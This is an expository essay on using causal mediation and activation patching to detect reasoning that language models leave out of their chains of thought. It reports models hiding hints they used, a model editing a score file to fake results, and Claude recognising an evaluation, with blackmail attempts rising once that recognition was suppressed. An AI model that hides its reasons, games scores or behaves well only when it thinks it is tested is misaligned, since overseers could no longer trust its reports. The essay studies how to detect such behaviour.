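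Suppose a layer holds only the words "spins webs" and "legs". A sufficiently flexible map can compute "spider" from those words and put it in the first coordinate. When we replace that coordinate with "bee", the map has to convert the new code back into an activation, and it can return one that makes later layers output 6. The map, rather than the network, has then done both steps of the reasoning.

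Sutter and colleagues learned such maps in practice, using a range of small Pythia language models and the indirect-object task. With a flexible map, they reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. They measured accuracy on held-out examples, so the map hadn't just memorised its training examples. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training. Rotations scored nearly perfectly only once the model was fully trained.

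Restricting the map to rotations therefore assumes that the model stores "which animal" along straight directions that researchers can exchange independently of the rest. If it does, a high score on the trained model and a low score on an untrained copy are good evidence for the step. If the model stores the animal in a more complicated form, a rotation may miss a step that the model uses. A more flexible map might find that step, but it might also create one that the model doesn't use, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be.

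The assumption also affects where a step seems to be. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, the intermediate results looked much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones when the search used rotations. This difference disappeared when the search used a flexible map.

The theorem guarantees only that a matching map exists. That map may rely on complete knowledge of the network, may be impossible to learn from limited data, and may fail on new inputs. Researchers can therefore learn something by fitting a map on some animals and testing it on others. They can also report the simplest map that works. As the largest Pythia model trained, simpler and simpler maps were enough, which suggests that training had made the relevant information easier to use.

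### Edits that change the mechanism

An intervention can also change how the model computes its answer. In the toy network, the patch produced the hidden values (3, 2, 1), although the second unit is 0 for every input. Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2. Before the patch, the layer-8 block's output along the direction that matters to the name movers barely differed between the two name orders. After the patch, it differed strongly, with the opposite sign. Comparing patched activations with those from ordinary runs can reveal such cases.

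In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found that a model can also adjust to an edit in a way that hides what it normally uses. They studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it added three-digit numbers. The model wrote out the steps they edited, but editing an unwritten step would raise the same difficulty. In one example, the model adds 30 to an earlier result, 511, and gets 541. The researchers changed 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641.

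The model followed such edits only 21.1% of the time, which suggests that it made little use of the earlier result. The researchers then repeated the test but forced the model to use attention patterns recorded on unedited problems, and it followed the edit 73.3% of the time. When they used attention patterns from other edited runs instead, it followed the edit 14.7% of the time, so forcing the attention wasn't enough by itself to produce the increase.

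We can treat this as a mediation problem in which the edit is the cause and the attention pattern is the mediator. Let Y be 1 when the model follows the edit, and assume that it would almost never write the altered number otherwise. Then

total effect ≈ 0.21

pure direct effect, with ordinary attention ≈ 0.73

total indirect effect, through the change in attention ≈ 0.21 − 0.73 = −0.52.

These figures are approximate, partly because the attention patterns came from other addition problems. They suggest that the model's attention moved away from the altered number, which hid most of that number's influence.

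The effect also depended on which layer the researchers edited. When they changed the number's representation at a single layer, the model's answer mostly changed to match the edit in layers 5 to 19 and mostly stayed the same for earlier or later layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that an early edit leaves enough layers for the model to compensate, while a late one comes after the answer has been computed.

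Combining ordinary attention with an altered number puts the model in an unusual state, where it may rely on that number more than it normally would. We therefore can't take 73.3% as the true rate of dependence. Kang and colleagues conclude that interventions don't necessarily reveal the mechanism a model uses in ordinary runs. They point to work by Satchel Grant and colleagues on reducing the damage that interventions do to a model's representations.

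The spider swap could go wrong in the same way. After we replace "spider" with "ant", the prompt still contains "spins webs", and later layers may respond to the conflict by relying more on those words. A failed swap would then lead us to underestimate the role of "spider" in the original run. We could repeat the swap at several depths, both with attention free and with it fixed. If the results differ, we should report all of them.

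### What else differs between the prompts?

A patch replaces everything in M that differs between the two prompts. "Spins webs" and "makes honey" imply animals that also differ in class, habitat and number of legs, so M could carry any of these differences. The choice of prompt also changes the interaction, and therefore which parts of the model seem most important.

More prompts can rule out some of the alternatives. Bees and ants are both insects with six legs, so values of M from prompts about either should change the answer from 8 to 6 whether M carries the particular animal, "insect" or "six legs". We can then put the same values into a question about where the web-spinning animal lives. If M carries the particular animal, we would expect "hive" with the bee values and "anthill" with the ant values. If M carries only "insect" or "six legs", we would have no reason to expect different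 answers. The values come from questions about legs, so we wouldn't be copying in the answer. We would also need to repeat the test with new clues, in case M carries only a clue such as "honey" rather than the animal.

This approach tests only the alternatives that someone has thought of, and the topic of a prompt is easy to overlook. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of two small language models responsible for toxic text. If political prompts lead to more toxic text than others, a unit that responds to politics may seem to cause toxicity. The researchers grouped the prompts into three topics and estimated the average indirect effect through each block of neurons, with and without adjusting for topic.

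The adjustment weighted each prompt so that topic and prompt were no longer associated. Responsibility for toxic text was then spread more evenly across the blocks, more clearly so in Bloomz than in Phi-3-mini. An analysis that didn't adjust for topic would have made toxicity look more localised.

These experiments were preliminary, and toxicity differed only slightly between topics. In Bloomz, 6.6% to 8.7% of responses were toxic. The researchers also didn't test whether disabling the blocks they identified would reduce toxicity.

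Fotouhi and colleagues estimated effects from recorded runs, much as epidemiologists estimate them from patients' records. This method requires that any prompt could occur with any activation, but in a network the prompt determines the activations. To lessen this problem, they compressed the prompts and activations to 25 numbers each.

Patching avoids this problem, but a difference in topic can still mislead us about what the activation represents. If all our toxic examples are about politics and all our harmless ones are about cooking, each patch changes the topic as well as the toxicity. The simplest remedy is to pair prompts on the same topic.

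### From an average to one answer

Suppose that, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, 60% of the difference between the answers passes through the unwritten step "spider". The model might send 60% of the effect through that step for every pair, or it might rely on the step completely for 60 pairs and not at all for the other 40. The average is the same, but in the second case an overseer can learn very little from it about a particular answer.

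Real models vary in this way. For example, the heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit vary from one sentence to the next. Kang and colleagues found variation even among addition problems that differed only in their numbers. When the model only had to copy its final sum, it copied an altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original answer. They also report that most cases showed a mixture of dependence and independence.

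With a network, we can do all four runs on the exact prompt that interests us, but the results from one prompt are poor evidence about what M represents.

Wu and colleagues make this criticism of another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction using a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along that direction could make the model name Rome instead of Paris. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions would do this, and that the result supports only the trivial account that the patch makes the model give the other prompt's answer.

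We therefore need many prompts to establish that M encodes which animal it is, and then the spider prompt itself to measure how much the answer 8 depended on M.

### Building the route into the model

Developers could avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance where a network will represent each concept. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that does this by freezing a trained network and adding two parts. One converts the network's last hidden layer into a separate vector for each named concept, and the other computes the output from those vectors alone. For an aircraft following another in formation, the concepts are "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive".

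Every path from input to output passes through the concept vectors, so the effect that bypasses the full set is zero by construction. The length of each vector represents whether the concept is present, and its direction represents how the concept appears in that situation. A vector of length zero contributes nothing to the output.

Training also encourages three properties: the concepts present should together produce the right output, the contributions of separate concepts should be additive, and inserting an absent concept should leave the output unchanged. The last property complicates later tests, because if a model satisfied it perfectly, inserting "ant" would not change the output, even if the model used "ant" whenever the prompt implied one.

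Rountree and colleagues then estimated how much of the concepts' effect on the output came from concepts that were actually present:

| Task | New design with the extra training | New design without it | Earlier concept-based design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying in formation | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving a simulated car | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Identifying birds | not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

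The earlier designs recognised the concepts with at least 90% accuracy, but much of their output depended on concepts that were absent. In the formation task, two of the four concepts are present at any time, so if the effect were spread evenly, half of it would come from absent concepts. Most of the improvement came from the architecture. In the driving task, however, the new design reproduced the expert's actions less accurately than the earlier one.

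The architecture makes every route to the output pass through the named vectors, but a vector may contain more than its name suggests. When the researchers gave 10% of the training data wrong concept labels, the share from present concepts in the formation task fell from 97.3% to 71.6%. The model's accuracy at recognising concepts hardly changed, so checking that accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem. The method also relies on the list of concepts covering everything important. Removing one concept from the formation task lowered the share to between 79.9% and 94.6%, depending on the concept.

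The results also describe only the new parts, and the frozen network underneath may compute its own output differently. Rountree and colleagues haven't tested the design on language models. To use it there, developers would need a vector for every step a model might take, including steps they hadn't anticipated. Even then, a vector's label might not match what it represents, so the one named "spider" might actually represent "eight legs".

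## Separating the written route from the unwritten one

To test for a particular unwritten step, we have to find something in the activations that represents it. A coarser test avoids this by treating the whole chain of thought as the mediator and measuring how much of a prompt's effect on the answer goes through the text. Text is also easier to move between prompts than activations are, because anyone who can make a model continue from a given passage can put the chain of thought from one prompt after another prompt.

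A model produces its answer using only the prompt and the text it has written so far. If we change the prompt but keep the written text identical, and the answer changes, the effect must have travelled through the activations by an unwritten route. Suppose the text is "I need the number of legs this animal has." If the model answers 8 when this sentence follows a prompt about a spider and 6 when it follows one about a bee, the sentence can't explain the difference.

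The result shows that an unwritten route exists, but not which step it contains. The model may have inferred "spider" or used a memorised link between webs and 8. It may have done either while reading the prompt or later, at the positions of the written text, where activations depend on the prompt even when the words stay the same. If the prompt states the answer, the unwritten route may involve only copying.

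### Hints that models use without mentioning

Much of the evidence about unwritten reasoning comes from prompts with a hint added. In 2025, Anthropic reported tests that added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or fake metadata containing an answer. The researchers checked that the models used the hints, then looked at whether the chain of thought mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. For a more troubling group of hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%.

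The texts that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems made it mention the hint more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test environments they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often justified the wrong answer instead, for example with a long argument that fish causes cancer.

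These experiments establish that the hint had a total effect, then check whether the text mentions it. They don't measure which route the effect took. The argument about fish might have led the model to its answer, or the model might have given the same answer whatever it wrote, and the text leaves out the hint in both cases. Anthropic also pointed out that the questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought, and that it might be harder for a model to leave out its real reasons on a task that needed one.

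### Moving the text from one prompt to another

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the two routes separately. Let x be a question and x_h the same question with a hint. The model writes the text c for the first and c_h for the second, and p_h is the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Their two effects, averaged over questions, are

direct effect = p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)

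indirect effect = p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c).

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added but the text stays as the model wrote it without the hint. The indirect effect is the change in the answer when the hint is left out but the text is replaced with what the model wrote after seeing the hint. The analysis focuses on texts that never mention the hint, so a positive indirect effect means that the hint changed the text in some other way, which then moved the answer.

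They call the second quantity the natural indirect effect. With the hinted prompt as the clean prompt, it is the pure indirect effect, and the first quantity is the pure direct effect. Both start from the run without a hint, so they don't usually add up to the total. The interaction is a separate term, which needs the ordinary hinted run as well. Here are invented probabilities for the four runs:

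| | Text written without the hint | Text written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The hint's total effect is 0.90, but the pure direct effect (0.30) and the pure indirect effect (0.35) add up to only 0.65. The remaining 0.25, more than a quarter of the total, is interaction, which arises because the slanted text is more persuasive when the hint is also present.

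Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models (two versions of Llama 3 and one of Gemma 3) on three sets of science and common-sense questions. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for every model and question set. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma on two of the sets, but smaller for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on two.

Which effect was larger also depended on the form of the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when fake metadata gave the answer, while the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares appeared beside the right answers in worked examples. This makes sense if a model can copy an explicit answer straight from the prompt but has to work with a subtler cue as it writes.

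In Qwen-3-32B, a larger model that reasons at length, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the text written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was absent. If the hint raised that answer's probability overall, as it must have in nearly every case where the model switched to it, the direct effect and the interaction together were larger than the total effect. A cruder test by Zaman and Srivastava is consistent with this. They kept the metadata hint and replaced the entire chain of thought with three dots, and none of Qwen's 160 answers on one question set changed. With the black squares, the same replacement changed 47 of 65 answers on another set.

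Another language model judged whether each text acknowledged the hint, and it did so poorly. On 100 cases that were also labelled by hand, it had 36% precision (the share of its positive verdicts that were right), 31% recall (the share of real acknowledgements that it found) and 80% accuracy. These figures are consistent with a sample in which 16 texts acknowledged the hint, and the judge found 5 of them and wrongly picked out 9 others. In that sample, a judge that always answered "no" would have been 84% accurate.

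On that sample, about one in eight of the texts that the judge labeled silent acknowledged the hint. Some of the apparent indirect effect could therefore come from texts that openly relied on the hint. For the professor hint, the mediation analysis seems to have used only texts without hint-related words, which would remove most of the texts that acknowledged it. The researchers also repeated the three-dots test on texts without such words, and the results hardly changed.

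I find the main result convincing, and it complicates the idea of a written route. In one example, a question mentioned an "electrical path", and after the hint the model took this to mean a physical path that nothing should block. The hint influenced the answer through the text, but a reader would see only a strange argument. The decision to favour the hinted answer could be an unwritten step that came before the text and shaped it. A direct effect of zero would therefore not show that the model had written down all its reasons.

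### Patching the positions where the text stands

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, looked for the written route inside the model. They ran a model with and without a chain of thought. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the positions of the reasoning text with activations from the run without it. They measured D_text, the drop in the logarithm of the reference answer's probability, and D_control, the drop after the same treatment of an equal number of random positions elsewhere. Their CoT Mediation Index (CMI) for a layer is

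CMI = max(0, D_text − D_control) / (D_text + D_control).

They set it to zero if both drops are tiny. If patching the text costs 3 and patching other positions costs 1, the index is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. They define a bypass score as 1 − CMI. On questions from StrategyQA, a set that needs several facts per answer, the averages over all layers were low:

| Model | Mean CMI | Share of layers active on a typical prompt |
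|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.014 | 1.9% |
| phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored far higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times its size. The researchers suggest this is because developers trained the smaller model specifically to reason. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the index was close to zero for almost every question. On school mathematics problems, it tended to be higher for those that needed more intermediate calculation.

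A bypass score near 1 is weak evidence of a bypass. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that a model may read its text in an early layer and move the relevant information to other positions. Patching the text's positions in a later layer then has no effect, even though the text determined the answer. Averaging over layers makes the score more misleading, because a model that took all the relevant information from its text in 3 of its 36 layers could have a mean index of only 0.08.

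The formula can also hide a large effect. If patching the text and patching random positions each lower the answer's log-probability by 2 nats, the index is 0 and the bypass score is 1, even though patching the text makes the answer about seven times less likely. The score isn't a direct effect in the mediation-analysis sense, because the method never changes the prompt while holding the text fixed. Oddly, DialoGPT-large, an older chat model, also ranks above phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. The index seems more useful for finding layers where a model uses its written text than for showing that the model didn't use it.

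### Editing a rubric and checking the grade

When someone edits free-form reasoning, it is hard to say how the answer should change. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking a list of items true or false, each worth some points, and then giving the total. If the researchers change a 3-point item from true to false, the grade should fall by 3. The other tasks are checking claims through sub-questions, checking statements against tables, and predicting a program's output from a trace of its variables.

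The study tested 12 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. It measured how often each model's answers matched its own intermediate text, and how often they matched both that text and the edited version. On three of the four tasks, the second rate was on average 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the first. In claim checking, the rates were about 72% and 49%.

Part of this gap comes from its definition. The second figure counts only cases that match both the model's own rubric and the edited one, so it can never be higher than the first. With the chemistry rubrics, Qwen-3 32B matched its own rubric 85% of the time and the edited one 86% of the time, but matched both only 75% of the time. The gap is therefore 10 points, even though the model followed edited rubrics as often as its own.

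The program traces give much better evidence of a bypass. On these traces, the same model matched its own trace 66% of the time and an edited trace only 27% of the time. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, the figures were 74% and 17%. A strong model can ignore an altered trace and work out the output from the program, which is still in the prompt.

Somov and colleagues then had the models pass the intermediate text to an outside tool that applied the rule. In most cases, the gap fell below 3 points. They conclude that much of the gap came from the models' difficulty in applying the rule themselves. This explanation is plausible for adding up a rubric, but less so for programs, where the larger Qwen models had followed edits least often. The tool also forces the model to use the written route, since the tool's output is the final answer and the model only has to copy the edited text into it.

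Telling models to trust the edited text helped little and sometimes made things worse. Training them to prefer answers that followed the edits worked better, but unevenly. For Qwen-3 8B, the share of answers matching both versions rose from 52% to 73% on the rubrics. On claim checking, that share fell from 31% to 29%, even though accuracy rose from 63% to 92%. A model can therefore become more accurate and more consistent with what it writes without depending more on the text.

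### Which written steps matter?

A chain of thought can contain a few steps that decide the answer and many that don't. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, propose a True-Thinking Score for each written step s. They make small random changes to the numbers in s to get s', and do the same to all the earlier steps C to get C'. After each version, they make the model answer at once and record P, its confidence in the answer it gave after its full chain of thought. The score is

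½ × (|P(C, s) − P(C, s')| + |P(C', s) − P(C', s')|).

The first difference shows whether the answer depends on the step when the earlier text is intact, and the second shows whether the step can support the answer when the earlier text is wrong. They resemble the total and pure indirect effects, so the score can also detect a step for which another step serves as a backup.

The score was applied to three open reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, steps from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged about 0.03. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Even among steps in which a model seemed to check its work, about 12% in the Qwen model and 21% in Nvidia's Nemotron scored below 0.005, meaning they made little or no difference.

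The 2.3% figure makes written reasoning look less important than it may be. If a step is completely necessary but can't support the answer alone, the first difference is 1 and the second is 0, so the score is 0.5. A step that could support the answer alone but has a backup also gets at most 0.5. To pass 0.7, a step needs both differences to be high.

Asking for the answer immediately also puts early steps at a disadvantage. If step 2 of 40 sets up an equation, the model may still be far from an answer, so its confidence is low whether or not the equation is correct. This could explain why later steps scored higher on average.

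The researchers also found a direction in the activations that seems to control whether a model uses a written step. They computed it by subtracting the average activation for the lowest-scoring steps from the average for the highest-scoring ones. When they added this direction to an altered step that the Qwen model had been ignoring, the model gave a wrong answer in 55% of cases on another competition, AMC, compared with 4% for a random direction. When models had written a correct check but followed earlier mistakes instead, adding the direction restored the right answer in up to about 51% of cases. Zhao and colleagues treat the score as a probe, not a full account of a model's reasoning. A low score shows that the answer did not depend on those words at that point, but the model may have used the question, an unwritten step or nothing further.

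### When the text is a random draw

These experiments are simplest when a model always chooses the highest-scoring token, because each prompt then leads to one text. In ordinary use, models choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so there is no single text that the model would have written without the hint.

Whether a text mentions a hint is also partly due to chance, and an overseer usually gets only one text. Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 texts per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would acknowledge the hint. For Gemma with the professor hint, this was close to 90% at k = 16. The estimate rose steadily with k, as it would if each text independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. The rise therefore doesn't rule out random mentions, although Zaman and Srivastava take it as evidence against them.

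The simplest way to estimate effects with random text is to draw many texts from each prompt and average. Statisticians call the results randomised interventional effects. If G(a) is a random draw from the values that the mediator takes on prompt a, the indirect effect is

E[Y(a, G(a))] − E[Y(a, G(a'))].

Drawing the mediator independently works well when the mediator is the whole text and we compare one pair of prompts at a time. The random choices that produced the text can affect the answer only through the text, so an independent draw has the right effect on average. The method can fail when the mediator is only one written step, because earlier random choices may affect both that step and how the model uses it.

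Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, formulated the requirement that such a measure can violate. An indirect effect should be zero whenever the mediator carries no effect in any individual case. To see how it can fail, suppose that half of a model's runs start carefully and half start hastily, whatever the prompt. The hint points to 6 legs for the spider:

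- In careful runs, the model writes "8 legs" with or without the hint, and its answer follows whatever number is in the text.
- In hasty runs, the hint changes the written number from 8 to 6, but the model ignores it and answers 8.

The hint doesn't change the answer through the written number in any run. Suppose we replace the written number in each hinted run with a random draw from all the hinted runs. Half the draws are 6, so half of the careful runs, or a quarter of all runs, receive a 6 and answer 6. If we draw from the unhinted runs instead, every number and every answer is 8. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 25 percentage points, and it comes entirely from giving careful runs a number that only hasty runs write.

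*Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* describes a related defect.

According to the 2022 paper, interventional effects add up to a different total from the ordinary total effect. In the example, the hint doesn't change any answer, so the ordinary total effect is zero, but the interventional total is 25 points.

We could fix the example by drawing numbers only from runs that started the same way. If the hint also changes how runs start, the start of the text becomes a recanting witness and this fix stops working, because we can't say which hinted run corresponds to which unhinted one.

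Another approach is to reuse the same randomness for both prompts. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes token sampling as a fixed calculation plus noise. The model adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's score and chooses the token with the highest total. The method infers noise values that could have produced an existing text, then reuses them with the changed prompt or model. This produces a counterfactual for that particular run rather than just an average.

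Such a counterfactual depends on how we link the two runs. Suppose a model chooses A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%, and after a change of prompt each has probability 50%. In the run we observed, it chose A. There are several ways to link this choice to the other prompt, all of which give exactly these probabilities on each prompt:

| How we link the two choices | Chance that the model would still have chosen A |
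|---|---|
| Same Gumbel noise | 83% |
| Independent noise | 50% |
| One random number from 0 to 1, reversed for the second prompt | 17% |

In the last row, the model chooses A on the first prompt if the number is below 0.6, and on the second if it is above 0.5. We can't determine which row is right by sampling from the two prompts, however many samples we take. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) favours Gumbel noise partly for its stability, which means that if a change makes the observed token relatively more likely, the counterfactual run always keeps it. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that, because of this property, the method always raises the counterfactual probability of the token the model happened to choose. This can make a text look less sensitive to the hint than it would under another link.

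We could look up how the real sampling program uses its random numbers, but the answer might then depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the vocabulary. One useful comparison avoids the problem. We keep the text that the model actually wrote with the hint, remove the hint, and measure

p_h(x_h, c_h) − p_h(x, c_h).

Calculating the total direct effect, which is the pure direct effect plus the interaction, requires no counterfactual text. With the invented probabilities from earlier, it is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. This is how much this answer still depended on the hint once the text was in place.

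### Is reasoning mainly latent?

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues from results like these that we should by default study reasoning as a sequence of internal states that the text reports only in part. One rival view is that reasoning happens mainly in the written text. Another is that writing helps mainly by giving the model more computation. In support of this last view, Wang cites a finding that, on some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit of a chain of thought.

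To separate these views, Wang compared methods that change the text, methods that change the activations, and methods that only add computation, at matched cost on three models. The best kind of method depended on the task:

| Task | Most accurate kind of method | Lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Changing the activations | 1.9 points |
| Questions whose answers had to follow a written search plan | Changing the text | 2.3 points |
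| Harder mathematics that rewards search | Adding computation | 3.4 points |
| Writing code | No clear winner | 0.6 points |

On school mathematics, corrupting the text while preserving selected activations also did less damage than corrupting those activations while preserving the text, by 4.9 points. When answers had to follow a written plan, corrupting the activations did less damage, by 1.9 points. These small differences support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Wang presents the latent view as a default with exceptions for some tasks.

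Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave nine open models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", which the models solved by writing out each step. Depending on the model, linear probes could recover the final answer in only 18–26% of cases before the writing began and in 93–100% once it had begun. The probes could recover the intermediate value, B, in 29–67% of cases beforehand, so the models may have done some of the work early.

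Kudo and colleagues patched activations from one problem into another. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the written steps could change the final answer, while patching the original problem had little effect. Each result depended mostly on the last equation that contained the information it needed. They conclude that the models compute the answer as they write, and that the text faithfully reflects this computation.

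The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because a calculation can take place in the activations and also appear accurately in the text. Kudo and colleagues patched activations at the positions of the written steps while keeping the surrounding words the same. An activation at the written "5" could carry either the word the model has just read or a value it has just computed. Their experiment shows when the model does the calculation, but not whether the model has to write the result and read it back.

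Editing the written reasoning tests more directly whether the answer depends on it. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, edits to gpt-oss-20b's written arithmetic mostly had no effect on its answer unless the researchers fixed its attention, so a model that writes out correct steps may still have another way to reach the answer.

Kudo and colleagues' models also needed written working more than the strongest current models would. Their probes detected little sign of the answer to a two-step, single-digit sum before the models began writing, whereas GPT-6 Astra can solve far harder problems without any written working. For a model like that, a correct written solution to a short sum is weak evidence that the answer depended on the written working.

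## Using mediation tests to find reasoning a model did not report

An auditor can combine the tests described so far to examine an answer that a model's explanation doesn't account for. Suppose a school has a language model write a comment on each unsigned essay, then give it a mark from 1 to 10. An essay on patience gets a comment praising its structure and examples and a mark of 9, but the teachers think it deserves a 6. One sentence in the essay mentions breeding pigeons and sailing on the *Beagle*, so the model may have inferred that Charles Darwin wrote it.

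### Auditing one mark

The auditor first checks whether the details in that sentence affect the mark. She rewrites it so that the writer bred dogs and travelled by train, keeping the number of tokens the same so that positions line up. She also has the model continue from the same comment in both runs, so that the comment's wording can't explain any difference between the marks. Her outcome Y is the average mark, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, which lets her detect changes too small to alter the mark it outputs.

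Before reading any activations, she lists steps that could have raised the mark: "Darwin", "famous", "scientist", "Victorian" and "test". If she made the list afterwards, she could easily fit it to what she found. She also chooses five control concepts, such as "pigeon" and "ship", that shouldn't affect the mark. These have to differ in strength between the two essays, because otherwise patching them would do nothing.

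She then reads all ten concepts with the J-lens and patches each one in both directions, across the middle layers and at every position. Finally, she removes "Darwin" again while clamping "famous" at its original strength, to find out whether the model rewards Darwin in particular or any celebrated writer. Here are some invented results:

| Test | Result | What the auditor may say |
|---|---|---|
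| Change the clue but keep the comment | Y falls from 8.8 to 6.4 | The clue raised this mark by 2.4 points, and the comment's wording doesn't explain it |
| Read the activations | "Darwin" and "famous" are strong only with the clue, and "test" is always weak | The model held information about Darwin, which it may not have used |
| Remove "Darwin" from the original run | Y falls from 8.8 to 7.0 | This mark would have been 1.8 points lower without that information |
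| Restore "Darwin" in the rewritten run | Y rises from 6.4 to 7.6 | The information can raise the mark without the clue |
| Remove "Darwin" and clamp "famous" | Y falls from 8.8 to 8.4 | Most of the effect of "Darwin" went through "famous" |
| Remove each control concept | Y falls by at most 0.1 | Edits of this kind don't lower the mark by themselves |

The total effect is 2.4 points. The total indirect effect through "Darwin" is 1.8 points, and the pure indirect effect is 1.2. Removing "Darwin" leaves 0.6 points, which could come from another step or from a copy of "Darwin" that the edit missed.

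Other results would support different conclusions. If restoring "Darwin" raised the mark but removing it did nothing, she would look for a backup mechanism. If neither edit did anything, she could say only that the model held the information and that she had found no sign that the model used it. If removing "pigeon" lowered the mark by 1.5, her edits would probably be disrupting marking in general, and she would have to discard the result for "Darwin".

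Even the results in the table cover far too few essays to show that the model usually favours famous writers. They also don't show why "famous" raised the mark. The model might raise the mark because of the reputation itself, or it might interpret vague passages more favourably.

### Recognising a test

Anthropic's researchers did part of such an audit in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens readout included "leverage" and "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. The readout also included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

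The researchers tested only the last of these by intervention. They removed 28 directions for words and word fragments like "fake", "scenario" and "simulation" at every position in the middle layers, and ran the model 30 times on each of six versions of the prompt. The model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71% without the edit. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180. If the edit made no difference and the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would occur in the edited runs about once in 10,000 times.

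The edit therefore probably affected the model's behaviour, but in most edited runs the model still refused and argued that blackmail was wrong regardless of its situation. Recognising the test was necessary for its good conduct in at most a small share of runs.

It is less clear that the recognition acted as an unwritten step. The model usually went on to write that it was being tested, so removing the directions might have changed its behaviour by changing what it wrote. To test whether the recognition affected behaviour without being written down, the researchers could repeat the edit while holding the written reasoning fixed. They also compared the edited runs with unedited ones. Removing 28 unrelated directions would show whether any edit of that size makes blackmail more likely.

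To measure test recognition on a larger scale, the researchers built a score from the J-lens. The score is the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the readout, minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared it with natural-language autoencoders, which are trained to turn an activation into a written description, on about 94,000 positions in audits of Claude Opus 4.6. The autoencoder method flagged 198 positions. A randomly chosen flagged position had a higher J-lens score than a randomly chosen unflagged one 85% of the time (an AUC of 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5).

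A test with an AUC of 85% can still produce many false alarms when its target is rare. For example, a threshold that picked out 80% of the flagged positions and 25% of the others, which is plausible at this AUC, would find 158 flagged positions and more than 23,000 others. The autoencoder's labels may also be wrong, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with known facts about the model.

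Two further checks suggest that the score tracks something about tests. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards treating a conversation as a test, and fell when they steered it away from this. It also fell in all eleven evaluations whose prompts they rewrote to look more like real use.

### Models trained to misbehave

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares an untested readout to a scoreboard that tracks a game without affecting it. Most published alignment findings are still untested readouts. In a pre-release audit, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the J-lens readout as the model typed the false values. Anthropic writes that the J-lens "reveals its intentions", but the word could just as well describe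 what the model was visibly doing.

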